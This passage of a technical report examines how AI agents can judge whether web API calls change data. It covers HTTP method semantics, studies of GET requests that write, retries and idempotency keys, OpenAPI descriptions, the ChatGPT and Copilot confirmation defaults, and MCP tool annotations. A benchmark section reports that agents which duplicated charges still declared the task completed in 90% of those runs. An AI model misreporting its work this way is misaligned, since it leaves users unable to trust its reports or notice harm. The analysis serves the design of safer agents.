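On 407 sites, at least one POST also worked as a GET. This is 4.1% of all the sites, or 15% of the 2,734 where the program had a POST it could convert. By route, which is roughly an address plus the format of the data sent to it, the figure was 7.8% (646 of 8,291).

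These rates measure how often requests work with either method, not how often GET requests change data. Searching and filtering made up the largest group of interchangeable requests, at 31%, and using either method for them does no harm. To avoid doing damage, the crawler skipped buttons and addresses whose wording suggested a deletion, a logout or another change of state, so the measurement doesn't show whether deletions are interchangeable more or less often than searches.

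When the same code handles GET and POST requests, a GET does whatever the POST does, so the method is a less reliable sign of whether a request has side effects. Golinelli and colleagues found that some web languages and frameworks make this easy. In plain PHP, and in some configurations of Spring MVC and ASP.NET Core, a script can accept either method and read parameters from either the URL or the request body unless the developer adds a check. In Laravel, Flask and Rails, the developer must first set the route to accept more than one method.

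An agent that submits a site's forms unchanged will send a POST where the site intended one, and can treat it as a possible write. An agent that builds its own URLs runs a greater risk. If it turns a form into a GET just to look at the result, it may carry out the action the form was for.

### Older counts

Before CRUDinfer, researchers mostly judged HTTP methods from documentation. In *Assessing the Linguistic Design Quality of APIs of Distributed Systems and Microservices*, Dey, Cao and Palma (2024) used an automatic detector to compare each operation's method with the sentence describing the operation. They tested 809 operations in 21 APIs from companies such as Adobe, Shopify and IBM, and the detector found a contradiction in 64 operations, or 8%.

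Dropbox, which had decided to use POST for almost everything, accounted for 20 of the 64 reported contradictions but only 32 of the 809 operations. Without Dropbox, the rate is 5.7%. However, in a sample that three professionals checked by hand, the detector found only 58% of the real contradictions, and 79% of those it reported were real. If it did equally well on all 809 operations, the true number of contradictions would be about 87, or 11%.

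Many of these contradictions would not mislead a careful agent. For example, an Adobe operation described as "Bulk delete multiple data sources" uses POST instead of the customary DELETE, but an agent that treats POST as a possible write would be right. Dey and colleagues don't report separately how many GET operations were described as writes.

Neumann, Laranjeiro and Bernardino (2018), in *An Analysis of Public REST Web Service APIs*, read the documentation of 500 APIs from popular websites in 2017. They judged that 88% of the APIs used HTTP methods as intended. The other 12% offered only GET and POST, and used them for tasks such as updating and deleting. It is unclear how many of these used GET to delete data, and the paper's examples, such as `/deleteuser`, use POST. A third of the 500 APIs offered only GET and, according to their documentation, no way to change data.

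The oldest of these studies, *REST APIs* (Rodríguez, Baez and colleagues, 2016), analyzed the mobile internet requests that one data collector in Milan recorded on a single day in October 2015. It applied rules to the URLs of 18.2 million requests that had returned JSON or XML, formats that programs use to exchange data. A URL failed one rule if its parameters included a word such as "delete", as in `GET /api?action=delete`, and failed another if the name of a resource included such a word. On average, more than 95% of a host's URLs passed each of these two rules.

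A URL without the word "delete" can delete something, and the study's rules did not separate GET from POST. The data also excluded encrypted requests, which the network's operator estimated at 25% to 30% of its traffic. Sites at the time often switched to encryption when a user logged in, so the study probably missed many requests that could change a user's data. Almost all such traffic is now encrypted, so a network operator could no longer repeat the study in this form.

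### Why the rates differ

The five studies counted different things:

| Study | What it counted | Evidence | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasqua and colleagues | operations with the wrong method | source code | 22.8% |
| Dey and colleagues | operations whose method contradicts their description | documentation | 8% |
| Neumann and colleagues | APIs that update or delete using only GET and POST | documentation | 12% |
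| Rodríguez and colleagues | URLs containing words such as "delete" | traffic | under 5% on average |
| Golinelli and colleagues | POST routes that also work as GET | replayed requests | 7.8% |

None of these is the share of GET operations that write. The closest is the limit of 5.5% that follows from the CRUDinfer table.

Part of the gap between 22.8% and 8% comes from the different evidence the studies used. Someone who reads the code can see that an operation named `process` only performs a lookup, but a detector that compares words may miss this. Documentation can also be out of date. The choice of APIs may matter just as much. With the assumed share of Ohsome removed, the CRUDinfer rate falls to 10.6%, close to Dey and colleagues' rate of 11% after correction for the detector's errors. The agreement could be a coincidence, since both adjustments are rough.

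The violation rate also depends on whether one counts operations or traffic. A count of operations gives an unused operation the same weight as one that runs a million times a day. Neither measure matches an agent's calls, because the agent picks operations to suit its task. If an API has 99 harmless GETs and one that deletes old records, its violation rate is 1%, but an agent told to clean up an account will call the one that deletes. When the wording of a task suggests changing data, the agent should raise its estimate of the chance that a call has side effects before it looks at the method.

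The difference between public and internal APIs is harder to measure. Dey and Neumann worked from published documentation, mostly of well-known products, where outside developers would notice and report a GET that deletes. A company's internal API may have a single client, already written to work around its quirks, so a mistake can survive for years. The mobile traffic from Milan probably included such private APIs, since 41% of it came from apps, but it was impossible to tell from the URLs alone what those APIs did. Some of the small GitHub applications in CRUDinfer may resemble internal software more than Adobe's or Shopify's APIs do, but there are too few of them to calculate a separate rate.

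Mismatches also cluster by provider. In the data from Dey and colleagues, Dropbox had them in 20 of 32 operations, while six of the 21 APIs had none. An agent can therefore learn something about a whole API from a few of its operations. If one GET has an address like `?action=delete`, the other GETs in that API deserve less trust than the average GET. Similarly, if one POST turns out to be a search, the next is more likely to be one too.

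## Idempotent operations and repeated calls

Besides safety, HTTP also defines idempotency as a property of methods. A client can repeat an idempotent method without adding to its effect, which matters when a connection drops and the client has to decide whether to resend the request.

### The definition

In mathematics, a function f is idempotent if f(f(x)) = f(x) for every x. In software, x is the state of the system before a call, and f is the change that a call with fixed arguments makes to it. Setting a price to $5 is idempotent because setting it again leaves it at $5, but raising a price by $5 is not, because a second call raises it again.

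HTTP uses a looser definition of idempotence. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) restates RFC 9110's rule that a method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same "intended effect on the server" as one. If a request changes the server's state from x to f(x), and p(x) is the part of the state that the caller meant to change, the rule requires only that p(f(f(x))) = p(f(x)). Everything else, such as the access log, may change with each call.

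The earlier RFC 2616, Fielding's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, was stricter. It required N identical requests to have the same side effects as one, apart from errors and expiry. This conflicted with an extension for versioned documents, under which each PUT could store a new version. A participant in a working-group discussion, reproduced by greenbytes, wrote that a client that retried a timed-out PUT would get "some side effects it didn't bargain for". In 2007 the group decided to loosen the definition, reasoning that what matters is "the effect on the interface as expected by the client".

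The looser rule lets servers keep old versions and logs, but it means an agent can't infer that a second call does nothing. The agent can't even be sure that repeating a call leaves the intended effect unchanged because, as MDN notes, nothing prevents a server from putting a non-idempotent operation behind an idempotent method.

### PUT, DELETE, POST and PATCH

In HTTP, PUT and DELETE are idempotent because repeating a PUT leaves the same content at the address, and repeating a DELETE leaves nothing there. POST is not idempotent, since two identical POSTs may create two orders.

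PATCH changes part of a resource, and whether it is idempotent depends on the change. A PATCH that sets a phone number has the same result if repeated, while one that appends a line to a document adds the line again. HTTP classes POST and PATCH as not idempotent because neither method guarantees that repeating a request has no further effect, although many POST and PATCH operations are safe to repeat.

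Software relies on this classification when it retries requests. The HTTP standard, as quoted in *Idempotence in HTTP*, singles out idempotent methods because a client can repeat them automatically if the connection fails before it reads the response. Under a rule that Nottingham quotes in a draft on retries, a browser must not automatically retry a request that uses any other method unless it has some way of knowing that the request is idempotent anyway.

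Some libraries ignore the rule against automatically retrying non-idempotent requests. In *retrying of non-idempotent methods*, GitHub user F7502 (2024) reported that the HTTP library resty retried every method, and that a repeated POST had caused problems in the user's system. An agent built on such a library can send a write twice even if the model requested it only once.

### Hard cases

A second DELETE often returns a 404 ("not found") error after the first returned a success code. DELETE is still idempotent, as REST API Tutorial explains, because the second call leaves the server's state unchanged. When an agent retries a DELETE after losing its connection, a 404 probably means the first attempt worked. But the address could also have been wrong from the start, so the agent should check that the record it wanted to remove is gone.

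A PUT might update a project's status and email everyone on the project each time, so that a retry sends a second email. If the caller asked only for the new status, the request is still idempotent by HTTP's definition. If the caller set an option such as `notify=true`, the emails are part of the intended effect, and the server has broken the rule. Varnish's *rfc9110*, a copy of the current standard, gives a similar example of a PUT to an article's "current version" that also creates a separate resource for the new version.

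According to RFC 2616, a sequence of idempotent calls is not idempotent as a whole if its result depends on a value that a later step modifies. Suppose an agent archives a file by copying `notes` onto `backup` and then replacing `notes` with an empty file. These steps use the HTTP methods COPY and PUT, both of which IANA lists as idempotent. After one run, the text is in `backup`. If the agent loses track and starts again, it copies the empty file over the backup and destroys the text. Restarting a failed task from the beginning can therefore do damage even when each step is safe to repeat by itself.

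A retry can also overwrite a change that someone else made after the first attempt. Suppose an agent sets a price to $10 and gets no reply, a colleague changes the price to $12, and the agent then retries. The price goes back to $10. If f is the agent's call and g is the colleague's change, idempotence guarantees that f(f(x)) = f(x), but it doesn't cover f(g(f(x))). The agent can avoid this with a conditional write, which the server carries out only if the resource still has the version tag that the agent last saw. The retry also fails if the agent's own first attempt succeeded, because that attempt changed the tag, so the agent has to read the price to find out whose write changed it.

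Idempotence also does not limit the harm done by the first call. Kovalenko and Redchych put cancelling an order, which is idempotent, in their most serious class. Adding an item to a shopping cart is easy to correct, even though it is not idempotent.

### After a timeout

Suppose an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer $40, and no reply arrives. At least three histories fit what the agent sees:

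- The request never reached the service, and the customer has paid nothing.
- The service charged the customer, but its reply went missing.
- The request is still on its way, and the service will charge the customer later.

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov derive three anomalies from the three risky things an agent can do when it doesn't know whether a charge succeeded. If it sends the charge again, the customer may pay twice, which they call a duplicated effect. If it carries on as though the charge had succeeded, the company may ship an order that nobody has paid for, which is a missing effect. If it issues a refund to be safe, it may return money that the customer never paid, which is an orphaned compensation. They count a blind refund as an error even when it turns out to have been needed, because the agent was only guessing. A refund operation that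 first checks whether the charge went through avoids refunding blindly.

In a classical database system, such uncertainty is temporary because the participants run a recovery protocol that settles the outcome. A third-party tool usually runs no such protocol with the agent, so the outcome stays unknown unless the tool offers a way to check it.

An agent can list the customer's charges and resend only if the new one is missing. This works in the first two histories but not the third, where the charge is missing because it hasn't happened yet. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone can't solve this without a limit on how long a request can be in transit. Suppose an agent always completes the task within some time T when its request is lost, which it can do only by resending. If the request is instead late and arrives after T, the agent sees exactly what it would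 have seen up to T if the request had been lost, so it resends and the customer pays twice.

Checking is still much better than resending blindly. Suppose that of 100 timed-out requests, 70 were lost, 25 went through and 5 are still on their way. Resending all of them produces 30 duplicates. An up-to-date list of charges rules out the 25, so an agent that checks first resends 75 and produces 5 duplicates. If the service guarantees that no request takes longer than two minutes, the agent can wait that long, check again and avoid those 5, but Li notes that few APIs document such a limit.

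### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key lets an agent safely retry a request without knowing whether an earlier attempt succeeded. The client generates a unique key for each intended action and sends it with every attempt. The server performs the action once per key and returns the original result for any repeat. If a delayed request to charge $40 arrives after the retry has been processed, the server matches the key and does not charge again.

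Jena and colleagues' draft would standardize an HTTP header for this, `Idempotency-Key`, which makes a POST or PATCH safe to repeat. They recommend a random identifier as the key, and set out how a server should respond:

| What the server receives | Response |
|---|---|
| A new key | process the request normally |
| A known key, after the first request has finished | a reply consistent with the finished request |
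| A known key, while the first request is still running | error 409; the client can retry unchanged |
| A known key with different content | error 422 |
| No key, where the operation requires one | error 400 |

The `Idempotency-Key` header is still not a standard. Jena and Dalal (2021) wrote the working group's first version of the draft, and version 08, dated October 22, 2026, expires in April 2027 unless the group replaces it. Many payment companies already use idempotency keys, but in different forms. Stripe and Adyen use the draft's header name, PayPal uses `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square puts the key in the request body. An agent therefore has to read each provider's documentation. It may send the header to any server, but Jena and colleagues warn that without prior knowledge it "cannot assume the server will respect this request". A server may also delete old keys, and could then treat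 a late retry as a new request.

An idempotency key prevents duplicate effects only if every attempt at an operation sends the same key. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a worker process that requests a code merge, receives confirmation and crashes before recording it. When the system tries again, it must send the first attempt's key, because the server can't recognize the repeat if each attempt generates its own.

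Computing the key from the content of the request seems to solve this only partly. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), the key is a hash of the agent, the action, its content and a time interval. A retry that falls into the next interval would get a new key, and two identical purchases that the user intended could get the same one. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns that identifying calls by content can suppress legitimate repeats, but also that keys supplied by the model alone are unreliable. The client is probably the best place to create keys, because it can store one for each planned action before the first attempt.

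The server can also handle a repeated call incorrectly. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that logs agents' calls and reports a flaw the researchers found by reading their own code. The server saved a log entry first and marked the key as used in a separate step. If an error occurred between the two steps, the server released the key, and a retry would have created a second entry. No such duplicate appeared in their runs, but a database crash once created the conditions for one. Saving the entry and marking the key as used in a single transaction fixes the flaw.

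Even a working idempotency key doesn't establish whether a call took effect unless something follows up. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested what happened when responses to agents' calls were lost or delayed. Each of three simpler designs repeated an effect in 66 of 100 trials and never established what had happened. The full design repeated no effects and established what had happened in every case. With its follow-up after a crash switched off, it still prevented duplicates but no longer resolved the uncertain outcomes.

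### How often agents duplicate a write

Li measured how current models handle these situations in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Agents worked on tasks such as invoicing several customers and notifying the finance team, with an instruction to do everything exactly once. The sandbox caused a fault at a chosen write, and a hidden ledger recorded every effect, so a double charge counted even if the agent later refunded it. The study comprised 25,930 runs with nine models. The six strongest produced duplicates at these rates:

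| Fault | What the agent saw | What had happened | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | timeout | the write took effect | 0.5% |
| Misleading error | server error 500 | the write took effect | 8% |
| Late request | timeout | the write took effect 90 seconds after sending | 56% |
| Double delivery | success | the network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The models handled lost replies well because they nearly always checked before resending. When a request was late, they checked, found nothing and resent it while the original was still on its way. Rates for individual models ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Some agents waited before resending, but all 123 that waited at least a minute still produced a duplicate. Almost all of these were using a service whose records take time to appear. They waited out that delay starting from the error, but the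 delay only began when the late request took effect, at a time they didn't know.

The 74% counts duplicates that occurred without a retry by the agent, which had sent one request, received a success message, and so had no reason to act. Only a key on the first request could have prevented the duplicate, and only where the service accepted one. This explains why eight of the nine models had nearly the same rate, between 74% and 75%. Both high figures apply only to runs in which Li had planted the fault, so they don't measure how often agents duplicate writes in ordinary use.

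At first, only the billing service and one social platform accepted idempotency keys. Li then let every non-idempotent write accept one, documented the new parameter and changed nothing else. Across four models and a mix of faults, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs without being told to. When they retried late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Duplicates followed 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, and both retries that used a made-up key, such as the old one with `-retry1` added.

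The alternatives worked less well:

- **Warnings.** Adding "not idempotent" to the descriptions of writes left the duplicate rate at 24%, against 22% without the warning. The agents already knew to be careful, and the warning gave them no new way to find out what had happened.
- **Waiting.** When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave exactly-once results in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour achieved only 84%.
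- **Automatic retries.** A library that resent failed requests before the model saw the error cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%.

Giving agents a way to look up past writes can even increase duplicates. When a service had no such lookup, the strongest models asked a simulated human operator in 87% of runs and produced duplicates in 13%. When it had one, they relied on the result and produced duplicates in about 30%. Users may not find out, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

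### Failures across several calls

Some failures need no repeated call. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that has €1,500 for a trip and, to save time, books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. The flight is what they call residue, one of five further anomalies in their catalogue:

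| Anomaly | Example | What the tools would need to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Residue | a non-refundable flight remains after the agent abandons the trip | a working cancellation, or a temporary hold |
| Premature effect | an offer letter goes out before a manager refuses approval | a preview, or a way to delay sending |
| Contaminated speculation | invitations name a room that another branch of the task then gives up | a way to trace which effects depend on which |
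| Conflicting effects | two coding agents publish incompatible updates to the same file | an agreed order for writes to shared data |
| Phantom compensation | a supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | control over who sees the offer and when |

Idempotence doesn't prevent any of these, because each can happen when every call runs exactly once. Even an accurate `idempotentHint`, the Model Context Protocol's field for marking tools as safe to repeat, would not indicate them.

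A price quote would have been enough for the trip, because the agent could have added up the two prices before booking anything. A quote would not help if the agent crashed after paying for the flight and found on restarting that the hotel was full. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no program above the tools can make several irreversible actions succeed or fail together. The airline and the hotel would both have to let the agent reserve first and confirm only once it held both reservations.

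## OpenAPI descriptions and the defaults built on them

An agent calling a web API often has more to rely on than the HTTP method, because many providers publish an OpenAPI description, the kind of file that CRUDinfer starts from. This text file, written in JSON or YAML, describes the API's operations, their inputs and outputs, and the access rules. According to the OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.1*, the current version of the format, a program can use such a file to work with a service without seeing its source code or other documentation.

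Here is an invented entry for a hotel's booking system:

```yaml
paths:
  /bookings/search:
    post:
      operationId: findBookings
      summary: Find bookings by guest or arrival date
      tags: [bookings]
      requestBody:
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              type: object
              properties:
                guest: { type: string }
                arrivalAfter: { type: string, format: date }
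      responses:
        '200':
          description: The matching bookings
      security:
        - hotel_login: [read:bookings]
```

The entry lists the path, then the method, then the operation's fields. Only the method, POST, suggests a write. The path ends in `search`, the operation's name starts with "find", the body contains search filters, and the caller needs only the `read:bookings` permission. Someone who reads the whole entry will probably conclude, correctly, that the call changes nothing.

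### What each field suggests

| Field | What it can suggest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Method | GET and QUERY suggest a read; PUT, PATCH and DELETE a write | POST is common for both, and some GETs write |
| Path | a word such as `search` or `cancel` indicates the action | most paths only name a resource |
| `operationId` | the verb in the name indicates the action | it is optional, and software may have generated it |
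| `summary`, `description` | the main purpose, in plain words | they may omit other effects |
| `tags` | a tag such as `admin` suggests powerful operations | most tags group reads and writes on the same resource |
| `requestBody` | a field such as `newPrice` suggests a value to store | long searches also need a body |
| `responses` | code 201 ("created") suggests a write | many writes return an ordinary 200 |
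| `security` | a permission such as `write:bookings` suggests a write | one broad permission may cover the whole API |
| `callbacks` | the server may send requests of its own later, so the call may have started something | most writes have no callbacks |

The summary and description come closest to stating what a call does, but the format doesn't check that they are right. In Microsoft's guide to plugins for its assistant Copilot, one example operation has the summary "Create a new reminder" and a description about creating a budget, presumably because someone copied the text from another example. An agent would still expect a write from either. It is harder to guard against text that is accurate but incomplete, such as "Get an invoice" for a call that also marks the invoice as received.

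A read and a write can declare the same response. In one of the specification's examples, a GET operation returns pets and a COPY operation on the same path copies them. Both declare a 200 response described as "pet response" and containing a list of pets.

The names under `security` are scopes, which are permissions that a caller's access token must include. They can be better evidence than the other fields because a server may check them, in which case a token with only a read scope can't be used to write. But the provider chooses the names and decides what each scope allows. An operation without its own `security` entry inherits the entry for the whole API. If that entry lists `write:bookings`, even a search will appear to need permission to write.

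### No standard field for side effects

OpenAPI 3.2.1 defines twelve fields for an operation, and none of them records whether the operation changes anything. One of them, `deprecated`, is a true-or-false field for marking operations that callers should avoid, so a similar field for read-only operations would have fitted the format easily. The HTTP method is therefore the only standard declaration of side effects in an OpenAPI description.

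Version 3.2 made that declaration more useful by adding a `query` field next to `get` and `post`. Mitchell's *What's new in OpenAPI 3.2* dates the release to September 2025. Version 3.2.1 refers to the finished QUERY standard. Once the hotel's server accepts QUERY, the provider can change `post:` to `query:` in the entry above. An agent would then not have to infer from names that the search is safe.

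OpenAPI 3.0 (2017) and 3.1 (2021) have no standard place for QUERY, but the OpenAPI Initiative's *Extension Field Registry* lists an extension for them that can hold it, `x-oai-additionalOperations`. Extensions are fields whose names begin with `x-`, and companies can define their own. OpenAI used one to add the missing information about side effects.

### The flag in GPT Actions

GPT Actions let a custom version of ChatGPT (a "GPT") call an outside API. The person building the GPT supplies an OpenAPI description and can add the field `x-openai-isConsequential` to each operation. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives booking and paying for a hotel room as an example of a consequential action. The field works as follows:

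- If it is true, ChatGPT asks the user before every call.
- If it is false, the user also gets an "Always allow" button, which stops further questions.
- If it is missing, GET operations count as false and all others as true.

Users therefore have to confirm even a call marked false the first time, when they can choose whether to be asked again. Taken literally, the default also counts QUERY as consequential, although HTTP defines it as safe. If the hotel moved its search from POST to QUERY, its users would still have to confirm every search until someone set the flag to false.

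OpenAI will retire custom GPTs on December 11, 2026, according to its *Configuring actions in GPTs*. Workspaces that have an approved deferral or fall under FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, have until February 28, 2027. Users with personal accounts can no longer create GPTs. OpenAI wants builders to move to plugins, but actions do not transfer automatically, so builders have to set up a replacement for each connection.

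### Copilot's defaults

Microsoft 365 Copilot remains in service and uses a similar default. Its declarative agents, which are versions of Copilot set up for a particular job, can use plugins that connect to an API with an OpenAPI description or to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server.

In November 2025, Microsoft described a default much like ChatGPT's. Copilot prompted the user before sending data to a plugin, and offered "always allow" for GET but not for POST, PATCH, PUT or DELETE. By March 2026, Microsoft had changed this so that Copilot prompts the user when it first uses a plugin and, if the user agrees, runs all later GET calls to that plugin without prompting. Calls using other methods still trigger a prompt each time, showing the data to be sent.

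The change makes GET matter more. Under the old default, users could turn off confirmation prompts for only one operation at a time, after seeing at least one request for it. Now a single approval covers every GET operation in the plugin, including ones the user doesn't know exist.

Developers can override the default with OpenAI's flag. In Copilot, setting it to false removes the confirmation prompt for an operation, and setting it to true adds one. Microsoft advises setting it to true for any action with side effects in an external system. Its example of a false setting, though, is `POST /reminders`, which creates a reminder. That may be sensible, since an unwanted reminder does little harm. But an agent can't take false to mean read-only, because developers may use it for any write they consider too minor to confirm.

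Microsoft's pages differ on how to override the default. A May 2026 version of the guide, which covers both kinds of plugin, shows only the MCP field `readOnlyHint`. Microsoft's reference for plugin manifests, the files that list a plugin's functions, refers to OpenAI's flag as `x-oai-isConsequential` and still describes an "Always Allow" option. Developers should therefore test whether their override works, especially if they rely on it to trigger a prompt before a deletion.

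### A search and a deletion

Suppose the hotel's API also has an operation `GET /bookings/purge`, named `purgeBookings`, which deletes all bookings before a given date. The provider has broken HTTP's rule on safe methods. Neither this operation nor the POST search has a flag, so the defaults apply:

| Product | POST search | GET deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Actions | asks every time | asks, and offers "Always allow" |
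| Copilot, November 2025 | asks every time | asks, and offers "always allow" |
| Copilot, since March 2026 or earlier | asks every time | does not ask once the user has approved the plugin |

In ChatGPT, a receptionist who looks up thirty guests in a day has to approve each search and can't turn the approval prompts off. The first deletion also needs approval, but if the receptionist clicks "Always allow", the next one runs without a prompt, even if the agent has chosen a much later cutoff date and deletes far more bookings.

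In Copilot, the receptionist might first ask how many rooms are free on Friday, which the agent looks up with a harmless GET. Copilot asks whether it may connect to the booking system, and the receptionist agrees. A week later the receptionist asks the agent to tidy up the old bookings. The agent calls `purgeBookings`, which deletes the bookings without a prompt, although Copilot still asks before every search.

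If the deletion is the first call to the plugin, Copilot does ask the receptionist to confirm it. But the prompt shows whatever text the developer wrote for it, or the function's description if the developer wrote none. If that description is "Maintain the bookings table", the receptionist may approve the call without realizing that it deletes anything.

In the CRUDinfer benchmark, harmless non-GET operations far outnumber GETs that write, which suggests that these defaults produce many more false alarms than missed writes, at least per operation. But the false alarms also reduce safety, because people who spend the day approving searches will probably stop reading the prompts, including the ones for real writes.

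Setting the flag to false on the search and true on the deletion would fix both problems in ChatGPT, and in Copilot if Copilot uses the flag. *Add OpenAI flags to OpenAPI descriptions* explains how anyone who uses an API, not just its provider, can add flags with an overlay, a separate file of edits that a tool applies to the description. Its example sets the flag to true on every POST. ChatGPT already defaults to true for a POST without a flag, so this overlay makes a difference only where the provider has set false, and it would not change `purgeBookings`. Anyone writing a better overlay first has to find the operations whose methods are misleading.

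### From a description to a set of tools

Developers can generate a Copilot plugin from an OpenAPI description with Kiota, a command-line tool, or with Microsoft's Agents Toolkit. Each operation becomes a function that the model can choose to call. In the plugin manifest, a function has a name, which must match the `operationId`, and can have a description and parameters. The function has no field for the original operation's method, path, tags, response codes, scopes or callbacks.

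Copilot still needs the OpenAPI description to make the call, so the client has the method and can apply its default for GET. The model may receive only the name, the text and the parameters. Leaving out the method helps with `findBookings`, because POST is misleading there and the other information all suggests a read. But if a provider gives the vague name `syncBookings` to an operation that uses DELETE, the method is the only warning, and the model may never receive it.

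OpenAI limits the description of each operation in GPT Actions to 300 characters, so a builder who shortens a longer description to fit may cut the sentence about side effects.

Microsoft's manifest also lets developers add information that OpenAPI lacks, by labeling a function with one or more of five kinds of data handling. `ResourceStateUpdate` is for actions such as booking a hotel room, and `DataExport` is for sending or writing data elsewhere, for example to a cloud file. Both cover writes, so a client that looked only for `ResourceStateUpdate` would miss some. A function without labels can't interact with other plugins or with the agent's other capabilities. This gives developers a reason to add labels, but the labels are still only their claims about how the function handles data.

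If a developer turns the API into an MCP server instead, the HTTP method no longer distinguishes reads from writes. In an example from Microsoft, an agent looks up a travel budget and then charges $500 to it. Both requests are `POST /mcp`. They differ in the body, which calls the tool `get-budgets` in the first and `charge-budget` in the second, so a security filter that looks only at methods and paths can't tell them apart. In an older version of the example, which used an ordinary web API, the charge went to `POST /budgets/charge` and was identifiable from the path.

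Clients then have to rely on tool annotations such as `readOnlyHint`, and software that converts an API has to set their values. The easiest rule is to mark every GET as read-only. This would wrongly mark `purgeBookings` as read-only. The annotation would look as though a developer had considered the operation's effects, but it would add no information beyond the HTTP method. Under the same rule, `findBookings` would not be marked read-only, even though it is.

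A converter can avoid these errors if someone records what each operation does. StackOne sells ready-made connections between agents and business software, and its *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) describes how it added an `effects` field to every action. StackOne computes the annotations from the field's values, which are read, write, delete, search and execute. The company argues that without annotations `list_contacts` and `delete_contact` "carry no risk signal at all". This is true for a client that checks only annotations, but a model can learn a lot from the two names.

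For the plugins that replace GPT Actions, OpenAI no longer relies on the HTTP method to indicate an operation's side effects. *Plugin guidelines* requires developers who publish an MCP plugin in the ChatGPT directory to set the main hints explicitly, and OpenAI tells them to base the values on what each tool actually does. Developers must also make each operation a separate tool rather than hide operations behind a generic executor, a single tool that takes the name of an operation and runs it. An executor would give `findBookings` and `purgeBookings` the same hints, which could not suit both. *Define tools* also advises against simply mirroring an internal API, and recommends splitting operations that differ in their safety risks or in whether the user should confirm them.

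## Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers AI agents tools, such as one that searches a calendar or one that deletes a file. The client fetches the list of tools from the server, passes it to the model, and sends the server whichever of the model's tool calls the client allows.

Every tool on the list has a name and a description of its inputs. Since March 2025, a tool can also have an `annotations` object with four true-or-false fields, called hints, that describe the tool's effects. OpenAPI has no such fields.

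### The four hints

The Model Context Protocol's schema defines the hints and gives each a default, which applies when the server leaves the field out:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Nearest older convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not modify its environment | false | safe methods in HTTP |
| `destructiveHint` | the tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | true | DELETE and PUT, as opposed to a POST that creates a record |
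| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | idempotent methods in HTTP |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool may interact with outside entities | true | a firewall's line between inside and outside |

The hints `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false, since a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything and is always safe to repeat.

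Taken literally, the definitions of `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint` are stricter than their HTTP counterparts. The HTTP definitions depend on what the caller requested, while the schema refers to any change in the tool's environment. A search tool that logs searches would therefore not count as read-only. Developers presumably exempt logs, as HTTP does, although the schema doesn't mention such an exemption.

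`destructiveHint` indicates whether a tool's changes are destructive or only additive, not whether they can be undone. A tool that sends email only adds messages, so its developer could honestly set the hint to false, even though a sent email can't be taken back. A client that skips its confirmation prompt for non-destructive tools would then send email without asking the user.

`openWorldHint` indicates whether a tool interacts with anything external. The schema gives web search as an example of an open tool and memory as an example of a closed one. A web search can be both read-only and open-world, because it changes nothing but may return a page containing an attacker's instructions. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers noted in March 2026 that this hint depends heavily on where the server runs. "External" could mean anything outside a company's network or anything outside one computer.

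### No hints, and contradictory hints

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification's page on tools, uses `get_weather` as its main example, a tool that returns the weather for a city or zip code. Its entry has a name, a title, a description, an icon and an input schema, but no annotations. A client that applies the defaults must therefore treat `get_weather` as a tool that may change things, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Only the last is likely to be true. If the client asks for approval before every call that might be destructive, the user has to approve each weather lookup.

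A weather lookup's name and description give a model little reason to expect that it will delete anything. But a client that looks only at the hints follows the defaults, which produce false alarms wherever developers leave the fields out. The project's own demonstration server, which developers copy from, had hints on only one of its 18 tools before *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (GitHub user olaservo, 2026) filled them in for all 18. The project merged the change in May 2026, more than a year after the hints came out.

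For a contradictory case, suppose someone converts the hotel's API from the OpenAPI example into an MCP server. The converter marks every GET as read-only and every operation with "purge" in its name as destructive. The GET operation that deletes old bookings then comes out like this:

```json
{
  "name": "purgeBookings",
  "description": "Maintain the bookings table",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
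    "properties": { "before": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["before"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": true,
    "destructiveHint": true
  }
}
```

The schema says that `destructiveHint` has no meaning when `readOnlyHint` is true, as it is here. A client that follows that rule therefore ignores `destructiveHint`, which is the only correct warning.

Clients handle contradictory hints differently. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced in source code how 41 open-source clients handle an ordinary tool call. The code editor VS Code prompts the user before most calls but skips tools marked read-only, so it would presumably run `purgeBookings` without a prompt. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, skips the prompt for a read-only tool only if the tool is not also marked destructive, so it would prompt the user. Codex CLI's rule seems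 better, because contradictory hints show that nobody checked them, and the client may as well go back to the defaults.

A tool that sets only `readOnlyHint: true` can look contradictory too, because the missing `destructiveHint` defaults to true. This is harmless if the client reads `readOnlyHint` first. A client that reads each field separately would warn the user that a read-only tool, such as a search, may be destructive.

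### The dispute over trust

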